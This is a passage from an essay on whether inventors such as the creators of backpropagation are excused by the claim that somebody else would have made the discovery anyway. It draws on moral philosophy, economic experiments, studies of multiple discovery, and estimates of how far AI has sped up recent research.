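3. The inventor's decision to publish therefore made no difference for the worse.
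4. People are not to blame for a harm if their decision made no difference for the worse.
5. The inventor is therefore not to blame.

Step 1 is a claim about the history of science, probably true of some discoveries and false of others. Most philosophers who reject the excuse accept step 1 and dispute steps 3 and 4.

There is good reason to be suspicious of this excuse. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the country would do better not to have such a programme, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job otherwise. Glover points out that there is always somebody willing to work as a hired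 killer, a gas chamber overseer or a police torturer. If the excuse justifies the scientist's choice, it seems to justify theirs as well.

### Side effects and stolen beans

Glover rejects step 3 but does not dispute step 4. He defends consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for an ethics course, attributes to him the view that an action isn't wrong if it would really make no difference. He objects that very few actions are like this.

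Even if somebody else would develop the same weapon, a scientist's decision to take or refuse the job has side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, which the next candidate might not have bothered to do if turned down. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research a little less respectable among colleagues, whereas a rival who didn't get the job would only have complained about the shortage of jobs. A scientist who takes the job can still campaign against such research, but will look like a hypocrite.

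Some of these effects grow. Glover calls them spirals and compares them to a run on a currency, where each person who sells lowers confidence and so encourages others to sell. Research fields can grow in a similar way, because each respected researcher who enters one makes it easier for students to follow. Hinton may have been replaceable as a co-author of the 1986 paper, but he also kept an unpopular field going and taught several of the people who later made it succeed. The argument that the method would have been published anyway applies only to his work on the paper.

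Glover also responds to people who say their contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 unarmed villagers, each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. One hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, although the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person has done a fraction of it. Each bandit's fraction is 1/100 of the total, or one whole lunch.

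In a field that publishes thousands of papers a year, researchers may be tempted to make the bandits' mistake of treating a small contribution as no contribution. If 100 papers each make it slightly cheaper to train a surveillance system, and together they make one cheap enough for a police state to buy, they all contributed to the harm. Each paper's share of that harm may be very small, though, and each may also have a share in a lot of good.

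Glover doesn't think it helps to give the weapons scientist the common reply, "What if everyone did that?" He draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how one describes "that". It would be terrible if every biologist worked on chemical weapons. But more specifically, the scientist is taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone in exactly that position did the same, there would be no more weapons than before.

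### George and the keener chemist

Glover admits that side effects won't always count against taking the job. The scientist might have no influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work. Bernard Williams had already described someone very like this in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973).

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife has to work to keep them all. An older chemist offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older man says that the research will go on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who will probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

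George has a better argument than the one in the five steps. He can say that taking the job would make things better, because he would do it less well than the other man. A consequentialist would probably tell him to take it. Williams thought many people would doubt that this was the right answer, let alone the obvious one. In his view, each of us is especially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people will do if we don't. George's opposition to these weapons is also part of what his life is about, and a consequentialist would have him set it aside because of somebody else's plans. Williams therefore rejected step 4, holding that a decision can be wrong even if a different one would have led to the same result or a worse one.

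Glover compares this to a line from Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture about letting the lie come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through oneself. He admires people who live like this, but he thinks that when such people keep their own hands clean, others usually suffer for it. He takes up another of Williams's cases, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen of them if a visitor shoots one. If the visitor said he couldn't do it, Glover would see a fine quality that influenced him too strongly. He would be much less impressed by a visitor who explained that he had read an article by Williams and now knew he should keep his integrity, even if nineteen people died who could have been saved.

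Glover is probably right about the visitor, and Williams himself thought the visitor should probably shoot. But saving nineteen people is a much better reason than slowing down a weapons programme a little. To slow it down, George would have to do mediocre work for years and hide this from his employer. Glover warns that it's hard to confine that much deception to one part of a life.

Williams's argument about integrity is of little help in assessing the inventors of backpropagation, because it concerns people like George, who would have to act against their convictions. Hinton acted on his for decades when hardly anyone agreed with him. The argument is more relevant to researchers today who are in George's position because they think advanced AI might well be catastrophic but work on it anyway, expecting less scrupulous people to take their place if they don't.

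### The assassin with a backup

Someone can cause a harm even if it would have happened without them. Step 4 seems plausible partly because people assume otherwise. Suppose an assassin shoots a politician, and a second assassin on another roof would have fired a moment later if the first had lost his nerve. The politician would have died either way, but the first assassin killed him. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because the first assassin's shot causes the death and prevents the second assassin from causing it.

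The Butterflies and Wheels opinion piece *If I don't do it somebody else will* imagines a group of young men who come across an old man on his own. One of them is determined that somebody will rob him, and nobody can talk him out of it. If another member of the group robs the old man instead, it would be absurd to call that robber blameless. The piece criticizes Tony Blair for saying in 2002 that if Britain stopped making arms, somebody else would supply them. It also argues that even consequentialists can't use the excuse, since an act with bad consequences is simply wrong. But consequentialists compare an act with what would have happened otherwise, which is why Glover needs to look for side effects.

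The history of backpropagation is partly a case of pre-emption. In 1986 Parker and LeCun had the method or something close to it, and might have made it popular if Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams hadn't. But researchers learned it mainly from the *Nature* paper and the textbooks that followed, so the inventors who wrote them are among the causes of what happened next, even if others might have taken their place.

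This shows that the inventors were causally responsible, but it doesn't show that they were to blame. The assassin is to blame because he shot a man on purpose, which is wrong whatever anybody else was about to do. Publishing a way to train neural networks isn't wrong in itself. If it was wrong, that was because of the risks it created, so comparing the inventors to an assassin assumes what their critics need to prove.

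A shopkeeper is a fairer comparison. Suppose he sells a kitchen knife to an ordinary customer, who later stabs someone with it. The shopkeeper isn't to blame, even if his is the only shop in town. Now suppose the customer comes in shouting that he is going to kill his brother. The shopkeeper is to blame if he sells him the knife, even though the shop next door would have sold him one. In both cases, whether the shopkeeper is to blame depends on what he knew, regardless of whether the customer could have bought a knife elsewhere.

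The same seems to be true of inventors. The 1986 group could hardly have foreseen the harm, and this would excuse them even if nobody else had been close to the method. A researcher who publishes something knowing it will mainly help criminals is to blame even if a rival is about to publish it too.

### Having no alternative

Another reason to believe step 4 is that it seems unfair to blame people for what they couldn't prevent. Many philosophers used to accept the principle that a person is morally responsible for doing something only if they could have done otherwise. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against this principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969).

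In the usual version of his example, Jones is thinking about committing a crime. Black wants him to commit it and has secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will make him do it if he is about to decide against it. Jones decides to commit the crime for his own reasons, and the device never switches on. He couldn't have avoided committing the crime, but he seems just as much to blame as he would be without the device.

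Defenders of the principle have spent more than fifty years looking for an alternative that Jones still has. Some say he could have avoided committing the crime *on his own*, since he could have hesitated and set off the device. Inventors had a more obvious alternative, because they could have chosen not to publish. But if step 1 is true, they couldn't have stopped the method from appearing. If Jones can be to blame even though he couldn't avoid the act, it's hard to see why inventors should be excused merely because they couldn't avoid the outcome.

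Frankfurt proposed a narrower principle, that people aren't responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they couldn't have done otherwise. The excuse depends on why the person acted, so a backup who played no part in the decision doesn't provide one.

By this standard, most inventors have a weak claim to the excuse. If George takes the job, he does so partly because the other man otherwise would. Hinton told Bostrom in 2015 that he continued because the prospect of discovery was too sweet, and said nothing about being replaceable. In 1986 he could hardly have thought that somebody else would otherwise do the work, because by his own account almost nobody believed in neural networks. He seems to have used the excuse to console himself afterwards, as he said himself. Suppose a researcher believes she is the only person with a dangerous result and publishes it anyway. She is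 no less to blame if she later learns that a stranger was about to publish the same result.

### When everyone has the same excuse

The excuse also causes problems when several people use it for the same harm. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Both bullets hit, and either alone would have killed him. Each shooter, like each of the three people who poisoned the lake, can truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway, so step 4 would clear both shooters.

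Parfit rejects step 4 for this reason. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. He defines the group that did the harm as the smallest group for which the harm wouldn't have happened if all its members had acted differently. In the case of the two shooters, the group is both of them. If a third person had been clapping, he wouldn't be in the group.

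Suppose only ten chemists are qualified to develop a weapon, and each would do it if the others refused. Whoever takes the job can truthfully say that nine others would have taken it. But if all ten had refused, there would be no weapon. Each has this excuse only because the other nine are also willing. Heisenberg and Weizsäcker concluded that the person who makes a discovery is no more responsible than those who might have made it. They took this to reduce Hahn's responsibility, but one could equally conclude that the others should share it.

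Holding the backups responsible would go too far if they did nothing. The nine chemists who never got the job may have had bad intentions, but they didn't make the weapon, and Parfit's group consists of people who acted. Backups who did act are different. If Parker and LeCun would have made backpropagation popular without the 1986 group, then on Parfit's test they all belong to the group that brought this about, and none of them can escape responsibility by pointing to the others. This doesn't make them blameworthy, since they can still plead ignorance.

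Weizsäcker himself moved towards a collective view. In 1970 he said that science was responsible for the means it put into other people's hands. That is fair, but science can't feel guilty or change its mind, so somebody still has to work out what this responsibility implies for particular scientists.

Glover worries about what would happen if everyone reasoned as he does. Most people don't think very subtly and tend to favour their own interests, so they would conclude that their bad behaviour made no difference far more often than was true. One of his replies is that people who understand spirals would notice and correct for this. Another is that a moral view can be true even if it would be better to keep it secret. The second reply may be consistent, but it makes the excuse useless as a rule for a profession, because scientists can't hold each other to a standard that works only if most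 of them haven't heard of it.

### Deciding and blaming

The fact that somebody else would have done it is more useful for deciding what to do than for excusing what was done. A shopkeeper who knowingly arms a murderer isn't excused because the shop next door also sells knives. But the other shop matters a great deal if he is deciding whether to stop selling knives, because his customers would walk a few metres further and he would lose his living for nothing. Similarly, a researcher who is thinking about abandoning a career to stop a method from appearing should want to know whether this would stop it.

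Suppose a method will do 50 units of good and 60 units of harm, for a net effect of −10. Suppose also that if the inventor doesn't publish it, there is a 90% chance that somebody else will publish it at the same time.

| What the inventor does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Holds the method back | 0.9 × −10 = −9 |
| Publishes it as a rival would | −10 |
| Publishes it with safeguards that prevent 5 units of harm | −5 |

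If nobody else could publish the method, holding it back would give 0, which is better than either alternative. If somebody else would probably publish it, publishing carefully becomes the best choice. This is the strongest argument for taking replaceability seriously, and a conscientious person could act on it.

If a method does more harm than good, publishing it is still slightly worse than holding it back, even when a rival would likely publish it in the same way. The likely replacement reduces the harm the inventor adds, but it reduces the good by the same proportion. It therefore can't make a harmful publication beneficial by itself, though it can make the added harm small enough for something else to outweigh, such as better safeguards or the inventor's need for a job.

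The argument also depends on being better than one's replacement, and people judge this poorly. If ten research groups each go ahead because they believe they are the careful one, most of them are wrong. The argument excuses only those who held this belief when they acted and had good grounds for it. Hinton, for example, didn't say that he published to keep neural networks away from worse people.

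The argument applies to credit as well as blame. In a 1995 lecture quoted by Lenk, the physicist Werner Buckel said it was dishonest for scientists to disclaim responsibility for what others do with their results, since they are all happy to take responsibility for the good that comes of those results. Anyone who says that somebody else would have invented backpropagation should also accept less credit for inventing it. Hinton accepted the Nobel Prize, but he has been more consistent than most. When he said that the field might have been delayed by a week or two without him, he was giving up credit along with blame.

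### What people do when someone can replace them

Economists have tested whether the thought of being replaced makes people behave worse. Most of the research follows *Morals and Markets* (2013), by Armin Falk and Nora Szech. In their experiment, some participants chose alone between receiving €10 and saving the life of a laboratory mouse. Others were buyers and sellers who could share €20 if they traded, but each trade killed a mouse. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, reports the experiment's main result: 45.9% of people deciding alone were willing to kill a mouse for €10, compared with 75.9% in the market.

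Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode morals, but in their experiment people deciding alone chose once, while traders chose repeatedly. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir found that the difference between the groups disappeared when both made repeated decisions. Falk and Szech's experiment also wasn't designed to isolate the replacement excuse. Each participant could trade only one unit, so at least one person in any pair who traded could have reduced the number of trades by refusing.

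Falk and Szech examined the excuse more directly with Thomas Neuber in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Some participants decided alone about one mouse, as before. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if even one member chose the money, all eight mice died. A participant who expected somebody else in the group to choose the money could therefore take it, reasoning that the mice would die anyway. Significantly more people chose the money in groups than alone. The researchers also asked participants how likely their own decision was to be decisive, and their answers largely explained the difference.

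Ziegler and colleagues (2024) built markets that differed in how easily traders could replace each other. An earlier version of the article (2020) describes the design in more detail. Each market had five buyers and five sellers. Every trade earned money for the two traders but cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Most participants thought this was wrong. Of 1,022 asked, 841 said it was socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself instead of giving UNICEF €1.50.

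In the first kind of market, each participant could trade one unit. In the second, each could trade three, but the market was also three times as large, so refusing to trade made as much difference as before. In the third, any participant could trade as many units as the whole market would take, so nobody could prevent a trade by refusing. The researchers then counted how many participants tried to trade units that would earn them almost nothing but still cost UNICEF a donation.

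| Limit on each participant | Could refusing prevent trades? | Tried to trade for a tiny gain |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | Yes | 16% |
| Three units, in a market three times as large | Yes | 32% |
| No effective limit | No | 83% |

The third market had as much trade as it would have had if everybody had been completely selfish. Given the 83%, it seems unlikely that a few unscrupulous people made most of the trades. The researchers checked by setting up markets in which all the participants had roughly average moral concerns, and they got the same result. In further sessions, participants who said they thought somebody else would step in traded more. So did participants whom the researchers had led to expect more trading from others by showing them selected information from earlier sessions. This last test matters most, because it makes the link between expectations and trading hard to attribute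 to selfish people assuming that everyone else is selfish.

Participants in all three markets disapproved of the trades about equally, so people in the third market cancelled vaccines even though they thought it was wrong. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers also report that people who had been in these markets became too pessimistic about their fellow traders' morals, because they saw everyone trading and didn't consider that the others also thought they were replaceable. That makes the excuse partly self-fulfilling, since people who see others using it have more reason to think that somebody would replace them.

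Some evidence suggests that clear norms can limit the excuse. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2017) reported that people didn't use it when a social norm classified the selfish action as immoral, but that without such a norm they were more likely to act selfishly if someone else could do so instead. The published version (2023) says only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. This weaker claim fits better with the vaccine experiment, in which a fairly clear norm didn't stop most people.

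### Markets and laboratories

Research resembles these markets in some ways. Several groups often work on the same problem, and a group that drops out can expect another to finish. The reward also goes mainly to whoever is first, so a researcher who holds back a result may lose the credit without preventing anything, while a trader who refuses loses only a few cents.

But the experiments remove nearly everything that makes an inventor's decision difficult. Every trade does a definite harm, everyone knows about it beforehand, and the only benefit is a little money for the traders. The consequences of an inventor's method are unknown beforehand, and many of them are good. Units in a market are also identical, so a replacement trader does the same harm at the same time. A second inventor may arrive years later, explain the method badly or, like Linnainmaa, publish it where few people will read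 it.

The norms are different too. Most participants in the vaccine experiment thought that trading was wrong, whereas researchers generally admire people who publish. If Bartling and Özdemir's earlier conclusion is right, the excuse should be especially tempting in a field like machine learning, which has no clear norm against publishing a powerful method. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on researchers.

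The experiments are more informative about deployers. Companies that sell similar chatbots to the same customers can replace each other quickly, and by the time they release a product they know a good deal about its risks. If Hinton is right that competition more or less forced Google to release a chatbot, its managers had a better claim to be replaceable than he had in 1986. But they could much less plausibly plead ignorance, which did the most to excuse him.

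## How often would somebody else have made the discovery, and how much later?

People who believe that inventors are replaceable usually point to cases where two or more people independently made the same discovery, known as multiple discovery. For example, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. Those who hold this view infer from such cases that a discovery is bound to come once the knowledge it needs is available.

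The argument that somebody else would have made the discovery anyway combines three claims: that somebody would have had the idea eventually, that they would have had it soon, and that the same kind of people would then have developed it in the same way. An inventor who uses this argument as an excuse needs all three to be true. If the next person would have had the idea fifty years later, or would have kept it secret, the inventor made a difference.

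### Counting multiple discoveries

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. The list comes from histories of science and technology. Four people found sunspots in 1611, for example, and three inventors found ways to produce aluminium between 1885 and 1887. Ogburn thought that inventions depended mostly on what a culture already had, so once there were boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to combine them. He was less confident about the wheel, which he thought people had probably invented only once.

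Robert Merton, another American sociologist, examined 264 cases for *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", a line quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. His evidence included many discoveries by Henry Cavendish that were unknown when he died and that other scientists later repeated. However, only about a fifth of Merton's multiples fell within a single year, and about a third were spread over ten years or more.

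The patent scholar Mark Lemley relies on both lists. His *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011) concludes that two or more independent teams come up with almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. He gives good reasons to expect this. When batteries become cheaper, many people can build portable versions of existing devices, and the laws of physics allow only so many designs to work. He also reports that between 90% and 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers. But companies mostly go to court over valuable patents, so this figure is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

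The historian Derek de Solla Price explained Merton's numbers differently. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. Several men reach for some apples, and nobody reaches for others. The share of apples that exactly *k* men reach for is close to e^(−m) × m^k / k! (the Poisson distribution), where *m* is the average number of men per apple, in this case 1.

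| Number of people who reach the apple or make the discovery | Apples, out of 1,000 | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in both Merton's and Ogburn and Thomas's lists of multiple discoveries. In 1979 he compared three explanations of multiple discovery, using 579 cases and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the theory that discoveries are products of their time, and then the theory that they depend on individual genius.

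If chance explains the lists, they are much weaker evidence of inevitability than they seem. In Price's example, 37% of the apples stay on the tree. When a man does pick an apple, there is also a 37% chance that none of the other 999 men reached for it, so somebody else would have taken it only about 63% of the time. Simonton argued similarly from the historical data that discoveries aren't probable enough to avoid a large proportion of complete failures.

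The 63% is only an illustration. Price's apples are all equally easy to reach, though some discoveries are harder to make than others, and nobody can count the discoveries that were missed. Models that fit Merton's cases equally well can give different estimates of that number.

### Problems with the lists

A list of multiple discoveries shows that they happen but not how often, as the economist Matt Clancy points out in a review of the research, *How common is independent discovery?* Ogburn and Thomas searched for multiples instead of taking a sample of all discoveries and checking how many had more than one discoverer. Ogburn thought that a list of inventions made only once would mean little, because nobody has any reason to reinvent something that is already widely known. He was right, but this makes the theory hard to test, because single discoveries don't count against it while multiple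 ones count in its favour.

Compilers also have to decide what counts as the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas credit both Archimedes and Simon Stevin with the principle of hydrostatics, though they lived about 1,800 years apart. They also credit Kant and Laplace with the same theory of how the solar system formed, while admitting that Laplace's version was more detailed. Lemley faces a similar problem when he says that Watt contributed a particular version of the steam engine and Edison a better filament for a light bulb that others had developed. Describing an invention more broadly increases the number of people who count as its inventors. But people bought Edison's particular bulb, and the details of a training method can likewise determine whether anyone uses it.

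Even when two people really do make the same discovery in the same year, this shows only that it was due at about that time, given how many people were working on it. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) points out that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. He worried that if governments saved money by funding only one group per problem, fewer people would be working on each discovery and it might become "anything but inevitable". Neural networks were in roughly this position before 2012, with few people working on them.

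### How often scientists get scooped

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics. Clancy reports that 63% said another researcher had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the risk of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5%.

The best data come from structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins. They have to put their results in a shared database, which usually keeps them hidden until publication. Hill and Stein used these records in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) to find cases where two teams had finished the same structure without knowing about each other. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

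They also surveyed 822 structural biologists and asked how likely a rival was to publish first after a paper had gone to a journal. The average answer was 27%, but the real figure was about 3%. This weakens the excuse that somebody else was about to make the same discovery. Scientists who offer it may be sincere, but these biologists overestimated the risk about ninefold in a field where they knew the competition well.

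This kind of study counts only rivals who had nearly finished. It misses anyone who would have made the discovery three years later, because they read the first team's paper and moved on to something else. To estimate how long a replacement would take, Clancy assumes that after a researcher drops an idea, the chance of somebody else publishing it is the same every year. If that chance is *p*, the probability that nobody has published the idea after 20 years is (1 − p)^20.

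| Chance each year that somebody else publishes the idea | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Time until a replacement is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | About 690 years |
| 2% | 67% | About 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | About 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | About 7 years |

The 2% and 3% rows are for typical research. Patents might belong nearer the top of the table. Until 2013 the US patent office held special proceedings when two applicants claimed the same invention, and it decided only 1,329 of these between 1998 and 2014, while granting millions of patents. The 10% row is Clancy's guess for an important idea.

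Clancy has good grounds for thinking that important ideas attract more competition. In the protein data, the most popular group of structures had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that scientists also finish the more promising structures faster, though they do worse work on them. But researchers compete only over ideas that already look promising. Clancy thinks the ideas most likely to be missed are those that turn out to be important but don't look important beforehand.

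Most researchers ignored backpropagation for decades, yet several people found it independently between 1970 and 1985. An idea can evidently be easy to find even when hardly anyone appreciates it, perhaps because people working on different problems come across it. The method was therefore more likely to go unused than undiscovered.

### Discoveries that might have come much later

Two wars offer a better test, because they kept scientists from reading each other's work. Clancy describes research which found that during the First World War, scientists on each side became 85% less likely to cite papers from the other. If discoveries were inevitable, the two sides should have kept making the same ones. Instead, the titles of their papers grew less alike each year. Part of the reason may be that governments wanted different things from their scientists, so the comparison isn't perfect.

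The Cold War limited contact between American and Soviet mathematicians. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might be able to help. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier, one of them told him they had done a lot of work on similar problems. Andrei Kolmogorov had trained generations of students in Moscow, and some of the fields they built up were much smaller in the United States. The United States had plenty of talented mathematicians, but they worked on other things.

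In April 2024, members of the forum LessWrong tried to list discoveries that nobody else was close to making. The discussion, *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, began with the complaint that nobody seemed to have made such a list, although Wikipedia has a long list of discoveries made independently by more than one person. One participant asked two chatbots for suggestions and rejected general relativity and the gene-editing tool CRISPR because other people had independently discovered them. The remaining suggestions included Mendel's laws of heredity, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conservation laws.

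Mendel presented his laws in 1865, but biologists neglected them, and nobody repeated his discovery for 35 years, until three botanists reported similar results in 1900. According to a reply in *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, Mendel may have changed little despite being far ahead of everyone, since genetics only got going after the rediscovery. The reply adds that a discovery with no known rival is hard to assess unless people ignored it for a long time. If biologists had accepted Mendel's work immediately, nobody would know how long the others would have taken to make the same discovery.

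Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, when he found that mercury loses all its electrical resistance when cooled by liquid helium. His laboratory in Leiden was the only one that could make liquid helium until 1923, so without him the discovery would probably have come at least twelve years later. Somebody else would almost certainly have made it, though, because measuring the resistance of cold metals was an obvious experiment once the equipment existed.

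These examples are hard to reconcile with the view that every discovery is made at a set time, but none of them shows that a discovery would never have been made. It is hard to imagine what could show that, since someone might always make the discovery later.

### The same idea in other hands

Even if somebody else would have had the same idea within a year, the consequences could still be different. Lemley argues that Watt's broad patents forced his rivals to look for other kinds of steam engine, and that one of these finally made steam practical. The Wright brothers used patent lawsuits to delay better aircraft for more than a decade. Other inventors were close behind in both cases, but who came first affected what people could build for years afterwards.

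Another discoverer would also have to get people's attention. Linnainmaa's thesis, for example, had almost no effect on neural network research. Merton points out that scientists often publish a result that nobody notices until someone else finds it again. He thought multiple discoveries were useful because each one gives the idea another chance of being heard.

Merton thought great scientists mattered even though multiples are common. He believed that others would eventually have made all of a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many people to do so. This is relevant to people like Hinton, who contributed to a field in several ways. Different people might have replaced him as an author and as a teacher, but no one person was ready to replace him as both.

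The claim that the same kind of people would have developed an idea in the same way is therefore the weakest part of the inevitability argument. It is also the hardest to test, because lists of multiple independent discoveries record who had an idea but seldom what would have happened if only one of those people had thought of it.

### How much did the transformer matter?

Economists and computer scientists have tried to measure how much individual methods contributed to AI. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They estimated that the transformer cut the requirement by a factor of between 3 and 46.

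This gives a rough idea of how long the field would have taken to make up for the transformer's absence. At one halving every eight months, a factor of 3 (about 1.6 halvings) would take 13 months, and a factor of 46 (about 5.5 halvings) would take 44 months. If other improvements had continued at the same rate, language models would have been one to four years behind. The delay might have been longer, since the eight-month figure already includes the transformer, and many later improvements were made to transformers.

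Gundlach and colleagues (2025) challenged this account in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho and colleagues' results implied that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much each had helped, and could explain less than a tenfold improvement. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power.

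Suppose a method makes training 3 times cheaper in a small experiment, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. After six such increases, it makes training 3 × 2^6 = 192 times cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their own measurements to the largest models and could account for a 6,930-fold improvement, most of it from the switch to transformers.

If their extrapolation is right, a few years of smaller improvements could not have replaced the transformer in the largest models. But the extrapolation is long, and nobody trained an LSTM at the scale of GPT-3 to check it. Their results also mean that the 2017 team's contribution grew because other people later spent enormous sums on computing power. Nobody, including the team, could have measured in 2017 how large that contribution would become.

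None of this shows that the team was irreplaceable, because a method can account for most of the progress in a field even if a rival was a month away from finding it. Attention already existed by 2017, and other groups wanted to get rid of the slow word-by-word processing that LSTMs required. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, Facebook researchers published *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, which described a translation network that avoided this processing by combining attention with a technique from image recognition. The incentive to try relying on attention alone was strong, and somebody else would probably have done so within a year or two.

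Without the transformer, other researchers might have settled on a different kind of network. In *Mamba* (2023), Albert Gu and Tri Dao described a network without attention that matched transformers twice its size, at least among fairly small models. Large language models might therefore have been possible without the transformer, though Gu and Dao published six years after it appeared and could learn from its success. Those models would have had different strengths and might have suited different chips. For most questions about harm, this probably wouldn't matter much, because a fraudster could use either kind of network to write emails.

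### Discoveries made by AI

All of these estimates come from a time when only people made discoveries. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. According to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

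From these results we can see how long a replacement would have taken, which is usually guesswork. If a mathematician had proved the local smoothing conjecture in 2000, it would have been 26 years before anyone else did, though other people would have said that somebody was bound to do it soon. Merton was right to worry about the people who try and fail, since many excellent mathematicians had tried to prove it and failed. But someone who proved it in September 2026 would have beaten OpenAI's models by about a month.

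For problems of this kind, the wait for somebody else to make the discovery has evidently become much shorter. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved another famous conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of an AI run. A company can start such runs whenever it likes and work on many problems at once.

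Mathematicians had stated these conjectures precisely and agreed that they mattered, and problems like that attract competition anyway. Inventing a general-purpose method is different, because nobody has written down in advance what to prove. Methods for training neural networks are somewhere in between. An AI system can quickly check whether a new method reduces errors in a small experiment, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the experiment can badly underestimate what the method will do in a large model.

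Some evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used internal data from the AI company Anthropic to estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. If the whole field found new methods twice as fast, a discovery that somebody else would have made four years later would be made two years later instead. But METR studied only one company and didn't measure how fast people or machines find new methods. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

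The leading AI companies train their models on much the same books and papers, so the models' discoveries are probably less independent than those of scientists who have never met. If one company's model can find a training method, a rival's model can probably find it soon afterwards. A researcher who says today that somebody else will soon make the same discovery therefore has a better case than Hinton had in 1986.

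If one researcher doesn't make a discovery, whoever makes it instead is now more likely to be a company. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their work on backpropagation in a journal, where anyone could read it. A company whose AI system finds a much cheaper way to train models has good commercial reasons to keep it secret. Its competitors might take months or years to find the same method, and until then only the company's customers would benefit and nobody outside its staff would know which risks to worry about.

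## What does a researcher change by bringing a discovery forward?

A researcher who makes a discovery that somebody else would have made anyway still changes when it arrives, and may change who controls it and how it develops. Hinton guessed that AI would have come a week or two later without him and, according to Sun, added that he didn't think it would have made much difference if he had worked on something else. But even a week or two can matter a great deal if enough depends on the date.

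### Date, control and development

The counterfactual impact of a discovery that was coming anyway is the sum of three parts:

impact = (time gained × value of each unit of time) + effect of different control + effect of different development

Any of these effects can be negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an academic publishes a cheap way to train neural networks a year before a company would have found it. The extra year of use does 10 units of good and 8 of harm, so the earlier date is worth 2. The company would have kept the method secret, but publication lets hospitals and fraudsters use it, which does 6 units of good and 9 of harm, so publishing is worth −3. The academic also writes software that makes the trained networks easier to inspect, and other people copy it, which adds 2. The total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1.

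People who say somebody else would have made the discovery are usually thinking only about the date. The other two parts are harder to estimate, but they can last longer, as the effects of Watt's patents did.

### Two weeks less to prepare

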